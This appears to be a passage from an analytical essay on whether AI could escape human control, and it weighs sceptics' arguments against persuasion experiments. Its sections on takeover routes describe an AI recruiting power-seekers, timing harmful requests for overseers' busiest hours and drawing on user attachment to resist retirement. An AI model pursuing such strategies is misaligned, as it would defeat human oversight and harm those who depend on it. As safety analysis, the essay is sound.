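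An overseer's advantages could be much larger than an extra pawn in chess. Refusal resembles the safe strategy in noughts and crosses, which works however intelligent the opponent is. An overseer can also precommit, by deciding in advance what to do and making that decision hard to change. For example, a company might forbid anyone to give a certain system internet access, whatever reasons the system offers, and require three signatures to change the rule. The system would then have to persuade several people through a slow process, rather than quickly persuade one tired person.

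Even a short warning seems to help. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) used a general warning that AI can sound confident while giving only one side of an issue, and a specific one that added which answer the AI had been instructed to promote. Overseers would usually have only the general warning, because a system with a hidden aim wouldn't reveal it.

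*LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (2026) also gives sceptics some support, since its participants tended to stay near their original opinions even after repeated exposure to AI arguments. Those whose opinions shifted more were more trusting of AI, more agreeable, more outgoing and fonder of hard thinking. This is reassuring about the public but less so about AI overseers, because a company might well hire them for their trust in the technology and love of difficult problems.

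A bigger weakness of the refusal argument is that refusal is a perfect defence only for somebody who never has to say yes. Even some gatekeepers in the AI-box experiment, who had no work to get done, gave in. Real overseers have to approve useful requests all day, so they need to tell good ones from bad. Suppose an overseer correctly refuses 99.9% of harmful requests. If a system makes 1,000 of them and the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Unlike Milov, who needed only a good average to win his match, an overseer may fail by approving a single harmful request.

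A chess player can't argue away a handicap during a game, but an AI system might persuade a company to give up its advantages over the system. It could point out, truthfully, that a rule requiring three signatures has delayed urgent work and never caught a problem. Precommitment therefore works best when the people who can change the rule don't rely on the system to judge whether it is still needed.

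### The difficulty of predicting people

A persuader has to anticipate how a listener will react, and some sceptics think that human behaviour is partly unpredictable even in principle. They appeal to chaos, in which tiny errors of measurement grow exponentially. If a forecast starts with an error ε (epsilon) that grows at rate k, and becomes useless once the error reaches Δ (delta), it lasts for a time

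T = (1/k) × ln(Δ/ε)

How far ahead a model can predict grows only with the logarithm of its accuracy, so better measurement brings diminishing returns. If, for illustration, errors about somebody's state of mind doubled every minute, a model a thousand times more accurate could predict only about ten minutes further ahead, and one a million times more accurate about twenty. Weather forecasting runs into this problem after about ten days, when detailed simulations become less accurate than guessing from past weather at the same time of year.

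Single neurons can behave chaotically in some conditions, but nobody knows how far this makes a whole person unpredictable. Even if it makes people hard to predict, a persuader rarely needs to predict far ahead. Each answer in a conversation gives the speaker new information, so they can adjust before their prediction errors grow. Similarly, pinball players can't predict the ball for more than a few bounces, but good ones keep it where the flippers can reach it.

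Chaos makes some kinds of manipulation much less plausible, such as using a single message to determine what somebody will do next Thursday. But an AI doesn't need to predict that far ahead to get an overseer to approve one request this afternoon.

### How much advantage intelligence gives

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, questions the assumption that the more intelligent side usually gets its way, since among people it often doesn't. Someone with an IQ of 130 earns only about $6,000 to $18,500 more a year than someone of average intelligence, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world. Money, allies, reputation and legal rights also help people get what they want, and a new AI system might have none of them.

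Grace also argues that human power comes mostly from shared knowledge and cooperation. A Stone Age genius might have struggled all day to fetch a pot of water, while an ordinary American today can order drinks from across the ocean. A system somewhat cleverer than any one person is therefore unlikely to outdo a whole society. The same applies to a system facing a well-run company, where an overseer can draw on the experience of hundreds of other people.

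The evidence about income is less relevant to persuasion. IQ tests don't measure skill with people, and clever people have most of the same limits as everyone else, such as being able to hold only one conversation at a time. AI also already has much of the shared knowledge that Grace describes, because it has learned from an enormous amount of human writing. Grace thinks AI would probably be better than people at absorbing that knowledge and at coordinating, though she calls this a guess.

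Grace's point about headroom, the room for improvement above human performance, is harder to answer. She guesses that there is a lot of headroom in general, but describes a possible future in which people are only slightly easier to manipulate than they are now. In that future, better advertisements soon meet better resistance, and superb AI prosecutors face superb AI defence lawyers. But such resistance takes time to develop, and an intelligence explosion might not leave people enough time.

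### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

*AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, makes the sceptics' most testable claim. It predicts that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". It holds this particularly for teams of humans, and especially for those using simple automated tools.

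Both predictions rest on what they call irreducible error, the part of an outcome that depends on chance and that skill cannot remove. They think human performance in forecasting and persuasion is already close to the limit. The AI Futures Project answers that forecasting has improved repeatedly since the 1980s, as researchers identified unusually good forecasters and learned to combine their judgements. Each improvement beat a standard that somebody could have mistaken for the limit. This is weaker evidence about persuasion, which has no comparable forty-year record of measured performance.

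The prediction's wording about self-interest rules out most of the evidence cited against it. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss earlier tests in which some participants only had to say whether they believed a claim. Others had to give up a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do willingly. Neither task shows that AI could persuade somebody to do something dangerous. Mercier makes a related distinction between beliefs that guide behaviour and beliefs that people merely hold. Many who say the CIA is murderous and all-powerful accuse it in public without apparent fear, while a person who had seen its crimes would probably keep quiet. Changing what people say they believe may therefore have no effect on their actions.

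*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, says experience is already refuting both predictions. It cites a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4, when it could tailor its arguments, out-persuaded people in most one-to-one debates, as well as several suicides linked to chatbots and a man whose AI companion may have encouraged his attempt to kill Queen Elizabeth II. The debates measured opinions, so they don't test the prediction about persuasion. The suicides and the attempted assassination involved terrible harm to the people concerned, but they offer no comparison with trained human persuaders, and it is hard to know what those people would have done without the chatbots. The 2026 contest in which AI beat expert persuaders doesn't settle the matter either, because its tasks were policy opinions and charitable giving.

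A fair test would compare AI with teams of trained people using simple tools, with each side trying to persuade similar participants to accept real consequences they would rather avoid. If AI clearly won across several such tasks, the prediction would be wrong. Ethics committees would rightly forbid the most dangerous versions, but the tasks could involve persuading participants to risk money they wanted to keep or break a rule they had agreed to follow. How large a margin would count as a clear win is still open to argument, because Narayanan and Kapoor don't define "meaningfully" and admit they aren't sure how much allowance to make for people's limited patience. For an overseer, the allowance hardly matters, because the danger is the same even if the AI succeeds only because it doesn't get tired.

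The prediction that AI won't be much more persuasive than trained people could also be right without protecting anyone. Skilled human fraudsters already talk victims out of their savings, and an AI that was only as good as they are could approach thousands of people at once. An overseer who approves a harmful request usually doesn't see this as against their own interests, because they think they are helping a useful system do its job.

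### What sceptics concede and still deny

In his biggest concession, Mercier told 80,000 Hours that a brilliant philosopher such as Peter Singer would probably persuade many more readers by talking to each of them and answering their objections. AI can do that. Mercier said he knew little about language models, but he still doubted that most people would spend the time. The interview predates most of the experiments on AI persuasion.

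In one of the futures Grace imagines, AI systems are so persuasive that people are constantly at risk of willingly handing them power, and the main protection is that everyone knows the systems' true goals. She concludes that extinction or a similar catastrophe from AI is a reasonable concern, but sees no good case that it is overwhelmingly likely.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. Their later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* warns that readers who came to share their view after GPT-5's disappointing release may have misunderstood it. They think people can keep control by limiting the power AI systems have, which would be much easier if fears of superhuman persuasion turned out to be unfounded.

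They still deny that AI will be much better than well-equipped people at getting others to act against their own interests. Mercier denies that even a far more advanced AI would be much more persuasive than the most charismatic people alive. Grace argues that greater intelligence would not necessarily win against people who have more money, more allies and the right to say no.

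## The case that control could be lost without superhuman persuasion

Even if no amount of intelligence would let a system talk a wary person into doing just anything, people could still lose control of AI to a system only slightly more persuasive than they are, to one they had trusted with too many decisions, or to one that worked too fast for them to check. On this view, the classic argument doesn't have to assume a system with exceptional social skill.

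### A small advantage used many times

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a 2026 essay on the discussion site LessWrong, argues that an AI could seek power without controlling anyone's mind. It could find people who already wanted power, help many of them at once and put more effort into those who made progress. Lenin failed for years until he got his chance during a war, and an AI could also wait for a crisis. The essay names the heads of AI companies as the obvious first targets, because they already expect good things from AI and their companies can reach almost a billion people through chatbots.

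Twentieth-century dictators show that human persuasion can help to win a whole country, but not how often it works. The essay concedes that most people with such ambitions fail. An AI would improve its odds by backing many candidates, but it would then have many accomplices who might talk. One reader asked what an AI would do with its new power if it still needed people to keep civilisation running. Another answered that the AI would convince everyone it was safe and speed up the development of robots that could replace those people.

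This route requires less social skill from the AI, since a modest advantage would be enough. It still depends on the assumption that the AI aims to gain power and keeps that aim through years of failure.

It also depends on small effects adding up. Suppose that a chatbot talks to somebody once a week and each conversation moves their opinion by half a point on a 100-point scale. A fraction *r* of the accumulated shift survives until the next week. After *n* conversations the total shift is

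0.5 × (1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹) = 0.5 × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

All the numbers here are illustrative.

| Share of the shift that survives each week | Shift after 10 conversations | Shift after 52 conversations | Most it can ever reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 points | 26 points | No limit in the formula |
| 98% | 4.6 | 16.3 | 25 |
| 90% | 3.3 | 5 | 5 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If none of the shift fades, a year of weekly conversations moves the person 26 points. If a tenth of it fades each week, the shift never exceeds five points, and it falls below two within ten weeks of the last conversation.

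Fading matters less if the system is trying to influence a population. If each point of average shift changes one in a hundred answers to a yes-or-no question, even the one-point shift in the bottom row would change a million answers among 100 million users. Some decisions also outlast the opinion behind them. An overseer who grants a system access to a server on Tuesday may have doubts by Friday, after the system has had access for three days.

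The formula assumes that the fiftieth conversation is as persuasive as the first and that nobody argues the other side. Both assumptions are unlikely to hold. Experiments are needed to measure how large the real effects are and how fast they fade.

### Attachment to chatbots

People who are fond of an AI system may act to help it. A reader of the LessWrong essay imagined a likeable but not especially clever AI whose admirers improve it, introduce it to politicians and discredit its critics. They might do all this without being asked, in which case the AI wouldn't need any aims of its own.

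Something like this happened with GPT-4o, a model that many ChatGPT users found unusually warm. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT when GPT-5 launched in August 2025, but restored it after users protested. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 original posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o. In a sample of 1,482 posts, *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found that about 27% expressed attachment, such as a sense of companionship, and about 13% described practical dependence.

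Wu reports that in November 2025 a member of OpenAI's technical staff called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned", meaning that it didn't behave as its developers should want. Users were therefore campaigning to keep a model that at least one insider considered unsafe. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which would make attachment a safety problem.

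The campaign kept GPT-4o available for about six more months. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, according to OpenAI (2026). A company determined to switch off a dangerous model would probably have moved faster, but a more popular model would have had more defenders.

Estimates of how common attachment is depend on what counts as attachment. In a survey of 2,028 British adults for the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), 33% had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the past year. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts such use at 8% weekly and 4% daily. The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026) found that 31% of regular chatbot users turned to them for personal and emotional support. Most of this use is probably harmless,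 since it includes talking through ordinary problems.

Worrying attachment is much rarer. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) estimated that 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages showed signs of heightened emotional attachment. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so 0.15% would be about 1.2 million people. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Severe attachment, such as users saying they don't know who they are without the AI, appeared in about 1 in 1,200 conversations, and severe dependence in about 1 in 2,500. Mild attachment appeared in about 1 in 150, according to Anthropic. Both companies used automated classifiers to study their own products, and OpenAI warns that small changes in method can greatly change estimates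 of anything this rare.

The people in AISI's survey then took part in an experiment that tested whether AI can cause attachment. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, made a language model more or less relationship-seeking by altering its internal activity. Each participant talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Compared with versions that avoided closeness, the relationship-seeking versions raised people's sadness at the end of conversations by about 6 points out of 100 and their reliance by 2.7 points. People also found these versions more engaging, but that advantage shrank from 11 points to 4 over the month, while sadness at parting grew.

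People's enjoyment of the AI faded but their attachment didn't, so assuming a single rate of fading is too simple. The growth in attachment came mostly in the last week, though, when participants were about to lose daily access, and a few points of sadness are far from enough to show that someone would break a rule for an AI. The reader who imagined the band of admirers also had the impression that engineers and security experts, whose support would be most useful to an AI, were among the people least likely to be won over by one.

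### Handing over decisions

People might give up control simply because the AI makes better decisions. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority*, written mainly by Katja Grace, runs roughly as follows.

1. AI systems become much better than people at making decisions.
2. People hand over most decisions where competence matters.
3. If AI systems make most decisions, people lose control of the future.
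4. A future that people don't control will be bad by their values.

The full version of the argument adds that AI could manipulate situations to make decisions nobody had assigned to it. Grace and Young (2024) leave this out of *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, and the argument works without it. They compare humanity to a child monarch, who holds official power but is too far behind the royal advisers to use it well.

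Each decision to hand work over to an AI can be sensible. Suppose a system is right about 99 requests in 100 and its overseer would be right about only 90. The overseer gets better results by approving everything. But after a few years of doing so, they may no longer be able to recognise the request the system gets wrong, or to take the work back.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies this reasoning to whole societies. It argues that economies, cultures and governments mostly serve people partly because people steer them through votes and purchases and, less obviously, because these systems need human work. A government that depends on its citizens for taxes and soldiers has a reason to educate them and listen to them. That reason would weaken if the government's revenue came mainly from taxes on AI companies' profits.

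Competition drives the change. A company that insists on close human oversight loses business to one that lets AI decide, and workers stop learning skills that they expect AI to replace. Losing control in one area also makes it harder to keep control in others. Companies that grow rich by replacing people can spend the money on political influence that protects the replacement. Kulveit and colleagues expect the loss of human control to become effectively irreversible, and say it could happen during an economic boom, when few people would be looking for it.

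This argument omits the step about social skill and doesn't require any system to seek power. Kulveit and colleagues say control could be lost even if each system did what its designers intended. The systems' aims still matter, because the fourth step fails if the systems collectively look after people's interests, as an honest regent might look after a child monarch's. The argument assumes that competition would reward systems for something else.

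There is some evidence that people do hand over their judgement. Sharma and colleagues found severe cases of conversations that could distort a user's beliefs in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, replace their moral judgement in about 1 in 2,100, and lead them to act against their own values in about 1 in 6,000. Anthropic says these users asked Claude what to do, or for a message to send, and usually accepted the answer with little resistance, rather than being passively manipulated. They rated such conversations more highly than average, except when they had apparently acted on Claude's moral judgement or advice and regretted it. Among conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, for reasons Anthropic can't identify.

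The study provides little evidence about overseers at work. The rate of moderate or severe cases was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle but below 1% in software development, and the researchers filtered out purely technical exchanges before the main analysis. An engineer who approves Claude's code without reading it wouldn't appear in the results. AISI's analysis of over 1,000 public tools that connect AI agents to financial services is more relevant. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of new tools let agents carry out actions such as transferring assets, instead of only reading and analysing data. The analysis covers what developers offer, not how much money people have entrusted to these tools.

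### Too little time to look

An overseer can also approve something harmful because there was no time to examine it. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* says that AI may change technology and society very quickly. If people don't have time to notice a problem, understand it and choose a response, their choices stop having much effect, and a future that nobody is steering will probably be bad. Grace and Young compare this to Tetris, in which the blocks fall ever faster until the player loses.

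As another hypothetical example, an overseer who receives 48 requests in an eight-hour day has ten minutes for each. If the system becomes ten times as fast and sends 480, the overseer has one minute for each. At 4,800, the overseer has six seconds, but the company's records would still show that a person had approved every request.

This argument involves no persuasion, so it again doesn't need the step about social skill. It does need speed, which was optional in the classic argument. The system doesn't need bad aims either, since one with good aims can still make mistakes that nobody catches. Bad aims would make matters worse, though, because the system could wait until the busiest hour of the day to do something its overseer would otherwise catch, whereas honest mistakes happen at random times.

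The same problem affects laws and safety research. AI Impacts quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who worries that people will have less time to act on what they have learned if dangerous systems follow soon after the first serious warnings. If progress ran at ten times its present pace, a law that took two years to pass would arrive after the equivalent of twenty years of progress at today's pace.

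But people can often choose how fast to go. A company could require at least ten minutes for every approval and let the other requests wait. Grace and Young also point out that AI can speed up people's part in the work. A second system could pick out the 20 requests that most need attention, although the overseer would then depend on that system's judgement. If the company refuses to wait because its rivals won't, it loses control because of competition. The argument from speed is most convincing where waiting is dangerous, as in defending against a cyberattack. Elsewhere it mostly turns into the argument about delegation.

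### How people might keep control

The LessWrong essay began as an argument between its author and a friend, who thought that society is much harder to take over than a computer because software stays vulnerable until somebody fixes it, while people notice strange events and push back. Jedlička (2026) makes a similar case against gradual disempowerment in *Why do we need social singularity?*. Jedlička argues that such scenarios include the feedback that makes things worse but leave out the feedback that would slow the process, such as protest, political conflict and reactance, the tendency to resist when one feels pushed.

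Some of this resistance has already begun. Local opposition has stopped data centres, and tens of thousands of people have signed a petition to ban superintelligence. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and organise, but argue that the companies with the most to gain would use their money to influence the politics and culture that resistance depends on. Jedlička is right that this isn't the whole story, but people could fight back and still lose. Jedlička also suggests that the worst disruption could come from people's reactions to the approach of powerful AI, possibly before it arrives.

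Competition between AI systems might also protect people. Companies are more competent than any one customer, yet customers mostly avoid being overpowered by them. Grace and Young suggest that people could likewise keep track of which AI systems deserve trust and make them compete for users. This should work well against a system that cheats people in ways they later discover. It works less well against a system they like too much. Claude's users gave higher ratings to the conversations most likely to undermine their judgement. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that they became steadily more relationship-seeking, by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. Companies can resist this competitive pressure. OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5 cut undesirable responses about emotional reliance by about 80%.

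People can also take back decisions they have delegated, if they still know how to make them. AI Impacts notes that software that does its job far better than people could doesn't generally seem to disempower them. Sharma and colleagues add that losing a skill need not matter. Someone who navigates by satellite and can no longer navigate by the stars has lost nothing they need to understand the world or act on their values. But an overseer who can no longer judge a system's work has lost a skill they do need for this.

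Such skills can disappear without anyone deciding to give them up. If a company stopped training reviewers and a tenth of them left each year, fewer than half would remain after seven years. The company could preserve the skills by having people keep doing some of the work, even when the AI does it better. That costs money every year, and the benefit comes only if the company needs to take the work back.

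## What experiments show about how well AI persuades people

The control argument assumes that an AI system far more capable than people would also be far more persuasive. In October 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI said he expected AI to be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence" (Lee, 2023, *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*). Researchers have since tested AI persuasion on more than 100,000 people. AI can now beat expert persuaders in short text conversations, but much of its lead seems to come from how fast it writes, and making models bigger has made them only slightly more persuasive.

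### AI against expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners. Three of the experiments measured opinions. Each listener rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and then rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told the listeners whether their partner was human. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political. Ratings can drift without any attempt at persuasion, so the researchers counted only the shift beyond the control group's.

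The AI persuaders were models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI that were told to persuade by providing information. They competed against four groups of people.

| Human persuaders | Number | Experience and preparation | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | Roughly the top tenth of 1,154 entrants in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
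| Elite debaters | 56 | Semi-finalists or better at major international competitions, with about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Typically about 10,000 career conversations, with a week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |

AI moved opinions by about 13 points in every comparison. The debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the policy issues themselves and were competing for a £1,000 prize and a bonus for each conversation. Even so, AI's lead over them was larger than their 3.6-point lead over random laypeople.

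By that measure, AI was clearly superhuman at this task, but it was far from controlling its listeners. Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to people. Just over half of the opponents who talked to AI still didn't support the proposal, although they had nothing to lose by changing their minds.

These averages could conceal a few brilliant individuals, so the researchers also estimated a score for each person in the first two experiments. The best was 9.9 points, against 13.9 for AI. Because each person had only a limited number of conversations, the method pulls unusual scores towards the group's average. Without that adjustment, three of the 318 scores were significantly above AI's, but chance would have produced about 16 if everyone had been exactly as good as AI. The results give some support to sceptics who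 say that history contains no master persuaders, since even the best individuals were close to the rest of their group, although AI still beat every group.

Altman's forecast has therefore come true in a narrow sense. By 2026 AI had passed the expert persuaders in these experiments but still fell short of people in general ability. But it had also passed the best people in parts of mathematics, so persuasion was hardly the first skill to become superhuman. By October 2025, Altman was more worried about AI persuading people by accident than about an intentional takeover, according to Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025).

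### Coaching the debaters and slowing down the AI

Hackenburg and colleagues tried to close the gap by giving 43 returning debaters about eight hours of coaching. The debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see how much each of their conversations had changed the listener's view. They could also see what AI would have written at any point in an old conversation. Afterwards they made about 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could easily be chance, and AI still led by 4.1 points.

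The researchers then limited the AI's speed and message length. It normally replied in less than a second with about 294 words, whereas a debater took 95 seconds to write 54. When the AI had to keep its messages to about 55 words and wait about 92 seconds before sending them, its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, with a margin of error of less than two points either way.

I think this is the most informative result in the literature, because it separates the effect of speed from the effect of insight. At human length and speed, the models were no more persuasive than well-prepared people, even though they had far more facts available than any debater and had been trained on an enormous amount of human argument. The result shows no sign of superhuman persuasion coming from a superhuman understanding of the listener.

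But a real AI system doesn't need to slow down, and the people who use it generally want long answers quickly. The experiment's chat window also slowed the human persuaders unnecessarily, because it blocked copying and pasting and didn't let them start typing until the listener had replied. A team with a file of prepared answers might have closed some of the gap, which matters because Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is about teams of trained people with simple tools.

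### The number of claims

AI's lead may come from writing faster, which lets it fit more facts into a conversation. At full speed, AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when it was slowed down. Participants rated the slowed version about 12 points lower (out of 100) for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by about half as much.

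Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims, measured on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect. After the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, AI no longer had a clear advantage. They couldn't tell why more claims would help. Each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that moves a particular listener. People may also take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing each claim.

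In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. The researchers randomly assigned the models different instructions. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Models told to appeal to the listener's moral values were less persuasive than those told only to persuade.

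The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, however, because the coached debaters made only about five checkable claims per conversation, less than half as many as the slowed AI, and were just as persuasive.

The effect of telling a model to use facts varies among newer models. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) gave the same fact-based instruction to seven models in experiments with 19,145 people. It made Claude and Grok somewhat more persuasive but nearly halved GPT-5's effect, from about 20 percentage points to 11. They measured the share of people who took the chatbot's side, so these figures aren't directly comparable with shifts on a 100-point scale. Citing sources and numbers had no clear connection with persuasion. Suggesting something to do, such as calling a state representative, had the strongest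 connection, but that may be because chatbots suggest action only after the listener has started to agree.

The volume of information is still the best explanation for AI's lead over the debaters. But none of these experiments changed the number of claims while keeping length and speed the same, so they can't show that the claims themselves cause the lead.

### Accuracy

In the contest with the experts, accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same connection with persuasion, and listeners could barely tell them apart. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked listeners whether their partner had lied or made things up, the answers had almost no correlation with the share of claims that were inaccurate (0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). People also felt they had learned just as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

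This fits poorly with Mercier's view that people are vigilant about what others tell them. Few listeners know much about the details of a policy proposal, and getting 294 words every time they finish typing leaves them little time to think. Vigilance may work much better on a subject the listener knows well, but these experiments don't show that.

Fact-checking rated 81% of more than 466,000 claims from the 2025 experiments as accurate. Methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o got only 62% of its claims right when told to concentrate on facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. Yet the false claims didn't seem to be what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to invent information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. The errors look more like a by-product of making so many claims.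 A system trying to mislead an overseer would not become more persuasive just by lying, but it could tell a useful lie with little loss of persuasiveness.

Models that aren't trying to persuade anyone seem much less of a problem. In an experiment by AISI, people who researched political issues with a chatbot ended up about as well informed as people who searched the internet. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones. AISI notes that other studies have found otherwise.

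### Getting people to act

Experiments on behaviour are more relevant to the control argument than experiments on opinions, because an overseer who changes their mind about an AI system does no damage until they approve something.

The fourth experiment in the contest compared how well Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers could raise money for charity. The canvassers came from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. After a conversation of about ten minutes, each listener could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a control group, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6p and Claude increased it by 21.3p. Claude persuaded more people to give, and those who gave also gave more. Listeners rated Claude as more empathetic than the canvassers.

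AI can also get people to sign petitions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), models tried to persuade British adults to sign real ones on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, they had to go to another website and enter a name and email address. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

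Surprisingly, changing opinions and getting signatures had little to do with each other. The models and instructions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Telling a model to concentrate on facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting people to sign, at 16.2 points. A mixture of all the techniques produced the most signatures, at 23.7 points. The experiments compared only 15 combinations in one case and eight in the other, so they could have missed a moderate relationship.

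AI changed opinions mainly among people who didn't yet support the cause, but it increased petition signatures mainly among people who already did. An overseer who likes a system and wants the project to succeed is more like the existing supporters, and may need little change of opinion to approve a request. The petition results are therefore more worrying than the opinion results. But participants were asked only for a signature or part of a £1 bonus, whereas an overseer who broke a safety rule could lose their job.

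### How long the effects last

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their listeners again, and 2,782 of those from the opinion experiments rated the proposals once more, five to ten months after their conversations. In this group, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Listeners from the charity experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after their conversation, and neither AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on what they gave.

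Most of the persuasion wore off, but people kept a small part of their new opinion for months, which they would have had no reason to do if they had only been humouring the researchers. The changes produced by AI also faded no sooner than those produced by people, although AI's long, rapid messages might have been expected to have a shallower effect.

The effect probably faded quickly at first and then more slowly. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. If that is typical, the effect shrank by about a fifth each week during the first month. To fall from there to a seventh after about ten months, it would have to shrink by only 2% to 3% a week. This suggests that each conversation has a large effect that soon fades and a small one that lasts, though the calculation is rough because the two sets of experiments used different models and issues.

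Nobody knows whether the small, lasting shifts would add up if a system talked to the same person every week, because these experiments didn't test that.

### Bigger models and better training

The believers' case depends on AI becoming more persuasive as it becomes more capable. Early evidence suggested that this improvement would soon stop. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) tested short messages on American political issues, written by 24 models, on 25,982 people. A model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) was about as persuasive as Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, which were probably more than 40 times its size. Larger models seemed to be more persuasive because they wrote coherently and stayed on topic. The best models already did both perfectly, so the researchers expected even larger models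 to be only slightly more persuasive.

Conversations left more room for improvement than single messages. In the 2025 experiments, a conversation with AI was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a message written by the same model. Persuasiveness also rose steadily with the computing power used to train the model. Each tenfold increase added about 1.59 points, with a plausible range from 1.07 to 2.13:

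extra shift = 1.59 × log₁₀(increase in computing power)

| Increase in training computing power | Predicted extra shift (points) |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.6 |
| 100 times | 3.2 |
| 1,000 times | 4.8 |
| 1,000,000 times | 9.5 |

Hackenburg and colleagues made only the forecasts in the first two rows. The other rows extend the same line, which was fitted to current models and may not hold that far. If an intelligence explosion made AI software a thousand times as efficient, and this had the same effect as a thousandfold increase in computing power, the formula would add about five points, roughly AI's present lead over elite debaters. That would be a real gain, but far short of mind control.

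Even this slow rise is uncertain for the most advanced models. The trend was clear among models that the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way. Among models that companies had trained by their own methods, the estimated gain was 0.32 points per tenfold increase in scale, but the true figure could have been between a loss of 1.2 points and a gain of 1.9. AISI, whose staff took part in the research, reports that persuasiveness increases with scale in both groups, but the estimate for the company-trained models is too uncertain to support so firm a claim.

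Training affected persuasiveness more than size did. Two versions of GPT-4o, apparently the same size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had changed the training that follows the initial learning from text. That difference is larger than the formula predicts from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

The researchers also tried training for persuasion directly. They trained a second model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict changes of opinion, then had it choose the most promising of at least 12 possible replies each time. This added 2.3 points to the effect of freely available models. The effect of a small model that could run on a laptop rose from about 6 points to 9, which made it as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o. The same method added only about 0.6 points to the companies' own models. Training a model to imitate the most successful past conversations hardly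 helped.

With the best combination of model, training and instructions, the estimated effect was 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. Nearly 30% of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate.

These gains show that developers can train a model to be more persuasive without making it more intelligent, so a system needn't be superintelligent to be an unusually good persuader. They also give some support to Bostrom's idea that an AI could develop social skill by working on it. But each improvement so far has been a few points, and the gains depended on tens of thousands of conversations with real people, which a system couldn't hold in secret.

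Chen and colleagues tested models from August and November 2025 and found that they were more persuasive than campaign advertisements. On immigration, chatbots raised support for a proposal by about 20 percentage points, compared with 14 for a video advertisement. An earlier study in a similar setting, using an older Claude model, found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion. Chen and colleagues conclude that models have become substantially more persuasive as their general capability has improved.

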